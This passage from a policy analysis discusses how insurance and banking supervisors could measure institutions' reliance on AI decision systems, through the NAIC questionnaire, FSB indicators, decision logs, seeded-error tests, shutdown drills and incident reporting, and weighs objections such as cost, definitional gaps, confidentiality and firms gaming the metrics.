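An inventory lists an institution's systems but usually doesn't show how many decisions each one makes. The most developed inventory in insurance has this weakness.

The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, formerly called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, is a set of optional questionnaires for state insurance regulators. Version 5.0, from August 2026, has four parts:

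- Exhibit A asks for the number of AI systems in each area of the business, such as underwriting or claims, and the number of models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact.
- Exhibit B covers governance. For systems that directly affect consumers, it also asks whether there is a human in the loop, whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.
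- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk models, including the date of the last test and whether the model automates decisions, augments them by suggesting an answer, or only supports them with information.
- Exhibit D asks about the data that the models use.

Exhibit A counts systems rather than the claims they handle, so an insurer with one system that settles 500,000 claims would enter a 1, while an insurer with six systems that each handle a few dozen would enter a 6. The question about staff cuts is useful because it is the closest the questionnaire comes to measuring manual capacity. Both lenders in the example would say that their models augment decisions, and the form has no question about how many errors their reviewers catch.

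Twelve states have tested the tool. The pilot began in March 2026, according to a meeting summary from the NAIC (2026), and was due to run through September. In June, the NAIC (2026) recorded that most states had chosen between one and ten insurers and two had chosen more. Some states used the tool's questions in examinations they had already planned, and others sent them separately. Regulators planned to adopt a final version in November 2026.

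During the drafting, the American Council of Life Insurers suggested excluding algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously. Regulators refused because such systems still influence people's decisions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). The exclusion would have removed any system with a nominal reviewer, including one like Lender B's.

Imsirovic told the regulators that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He suggested that an insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. That is a sensible minimum, but Lender B could produce 20 such examples every month. A regulator also needs to know how many errors people missed.

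### Regular returns and the FSB's indicators

Supervisors can track trends through returns, the standard forms that institutions send them at fixed intervals. For its October 2025 study, the FSB surveyed its member authorities and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most relied on surveys of firms, and a small majority of those surveys were voluntary. Only about a third of the authorities that supervise firms had regular or occasional reporting on AI as part of supervision. Fewer than half of all respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. Between annual collections, an institution could double the share of decisions it automates and halve the staff who review them.

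The FSB lists dozens of possible indicators, including the share of AI models in firms' inventories, the share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers, and the number of supervisory findings about AI. Another is the "degree of automated decision-making", meaning how far firms use a human in the loop or rely on automated decisions. The FSB gives no formula for this, but the automated shares by count and by value would serve as one. The list includes nothing like seeded errors, so an authority that collected every indicator on it still could not tell the two lenders apart.

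The list is stronger on suppliers. For instance, the FSB suggests checking which AI services appear in banks' recovery and resolution plans. Large banks must already prepare these plans for a crisis, so a supervisor could get this information without sending out a new form.

### Decision logs

Most of the indicators for review depend on a log of each decision. The log needs to contain the model's recommendation, the final decision, the times the reviewer opened and closed the case, and the documents the reviewer looked at. Many systems keep only the final decision. If a lender overwrites the recommendation when an officer changes it, nobody can calculate an override rate.

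Banks need fuller records for agents because, as Han points out, a log of the verdict does not show the process that produced it. A bank has to keep the model's settings, the results from its tools, the applicant's data and the exact version of the lending policy. It has to save the applicant's data because a credit record may have changed by the time an auditor looks it up again.

The institution may not control all of the logging. GFMA notes that the large AI suppliers often have their own logging systems, and that a firm with several suppliers may need to build separate monitoring for each. A supervisor could specify a few common fields, such as the time, action, amount and approver, and leave the rest to the firm.

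### Examinations and incident reports

Examiners can test claims that a return merely records. Since mid-2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC have discussed AI in every routine bank examination, according to Tolomia, who cites Reuters. The discussions are mainly fact-finding, and the agencies have not required particular practices. Most of the examiners' questions ask whether a control exists. A figure would often be more informative:

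| What examiners ask about | Figure that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How people review the AI's output | Share of seeded errors they catch |
| Whether the bank can shut the system down | Minutes to stop it in the last drill |
| Who can step in when it fails | Hours a week when such a person is on duty |
| Whether a backup plan exists | Share of decisions staff could make by hand |
| Whether the bank could leave a compromised supplier | Time needed to switch |
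| Whether the AI uses data it should not | Permissions held but not needed |

An examiner can also ask for documents the bank has already produced. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework mentions internal reports on significant changes, incidents, compensation to customers and dependence on particular suppliers. If the board already receives these reports, sending them to the examiner takes almost no extra work. If it does not, the examiner has found a possible gap in the board's oversight.

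Connecticut, one of the twelve pilot states, has proposed requiring insurers to test AI in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). If the proposal is adopted, a regulator could ask insurers for the test results.

Incident reports show how controls performed when something went wrong. A supervisor could add four questions to FIRE, the FSB's standard format for reporting operational and cyber incidents: whether the decisions were automated, how many the fault affected, how long it took to notice, and how long it took to stop. Firms would then be less likely to file an agent's mistake as an ordinary payment error. But a rise in reports may only mean that firms have become better at noticing faults, so the number of reported incidents is a poor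 measure of risk by itself.

### Objections to measurement

Insurers resisted the NAIC's tool before the pilot began (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Some objections to this kind of measurement are well founded.

The most obvious problem is cost, especially for small firms. A lender with 200 applications a month cannot sensibly seed 100 errors in one month, but it could spread them over a year, at about eight a month, and accept a slower result. Small firms that use the same software could also share a set of seeded files. Some authorities in the FSB's survey recommended cutting questionnaires to a few valuable questions, and one attributed its very high response rate to its simple form. The NAIC lets an insurer refer to answers it has already given another state. A supervisor should not exempt firms by size alone, though, because a small lender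 can automate everything.

Some national authorities use the EU's definition of AI, others have their own, and a few have none. Firms also disagree about whether a model they bought and then modified still counts as a supplier's model.

The automated share avoids much of this problem because it does not require a definition of AI. It is the share of decisions that take effect without a person first reviewing the case, whether an agent, a scorecard or a one-line rule makes them. Authorities would still have to agree on what counts as a review and as a single decision. Until they do, comparisons over time within one country will be more reliable than comparisons between countries.

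A harder problem is that firms may try to improve the measure without reducing the risk. Suppose a supervisor criticises Lender B for its low override rate, and the lender sets its reviewers an override quota of 2%. If they meet it without reading more carefully, they will make about 170 extra changes a month, nearly all of them to correct outputs, and wrong decisions will rise from 190 to about 350. Similarly, a minimum review time could lead reviewers to leave files open without reading them, and a lender that chooses its own seeded errors could choose obvious ones.

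Supervisors can make measures of reliance harder to game, but they can't prevent gaming entirely. They should not set a target for the override rate. They can supply the seeded errors themselves, unannounced, and re-examine a sample of overrides to see how many were right. A reviewer who rejects files at random may catch some seeded errors, but the sample will show how many sound applications that reviewer refused.

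Confidentiality limits what supervisors can publish. Fraudsters could benefit from knowing the largest payment a bank's agent can make without approval, and logs contain customers' personal data. The NAIC's tool provides for confidentiality under each state's law, and regulators using it are supposed to cite the relevant statutes when they ask for information. Supervisors could collect figures for each firm but publish only totals, as just over half of the FSB's respondents that collect AI data already do. Customers and investors would then be unable to compare firms and would have to trust the supervisor to act on what it sees. Supervisors rarely need customers' names for the indicators, and seeded files can use invented applicants.

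### What supervisors could collect now

Lenders and insurers probably already hold much of the necessary information, though in different departments. Most could work out the share of decisions that are automated from their decision systems, reversals from their complaints records, and their capacity to handle decisions manually from staff numbers and a short timing exercise. Contracts show the direct suppliers. For agents, the software settings contain the approval limits, and the systems that manage logins contain the permissions. A supervisor could ask for all of this in the next annual return.

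Measuring how many seeded errors are caught and how long it takes to stop the system requires tests, but not necessarily new software. A lender can insert false files by hand, as long as it ensures no money goes out, and can run a shutdown drill on a quiet Sunday. The first results will be rough, but they would still reveal a difference as large as that between 70% and 10%.

Other indicators need new logging at many institutions:

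- The override rate requires a system that keeps the model's original output.
- Review time requires a record of when the reviewer opened the case and, ideally, which documents the reviewer read.
- Actions per approval requires a record that links each of an agent's actions to the approval that covered it.
- Changes since last validation requires a dated history of the model, tools, instructions and permissions. Insurance regulators are already looking at change histories, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

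Institutions would do well to start with the logs for agents, because they cannot recreate them later. A bank that did not record which version of an agent refused an applicant may never find out, whereas a lender that forgot to time its reviewers this year can do so next year. Even a careful bank's records will miss some of a supplier's changes unless the contract requires the supplier to announce them.
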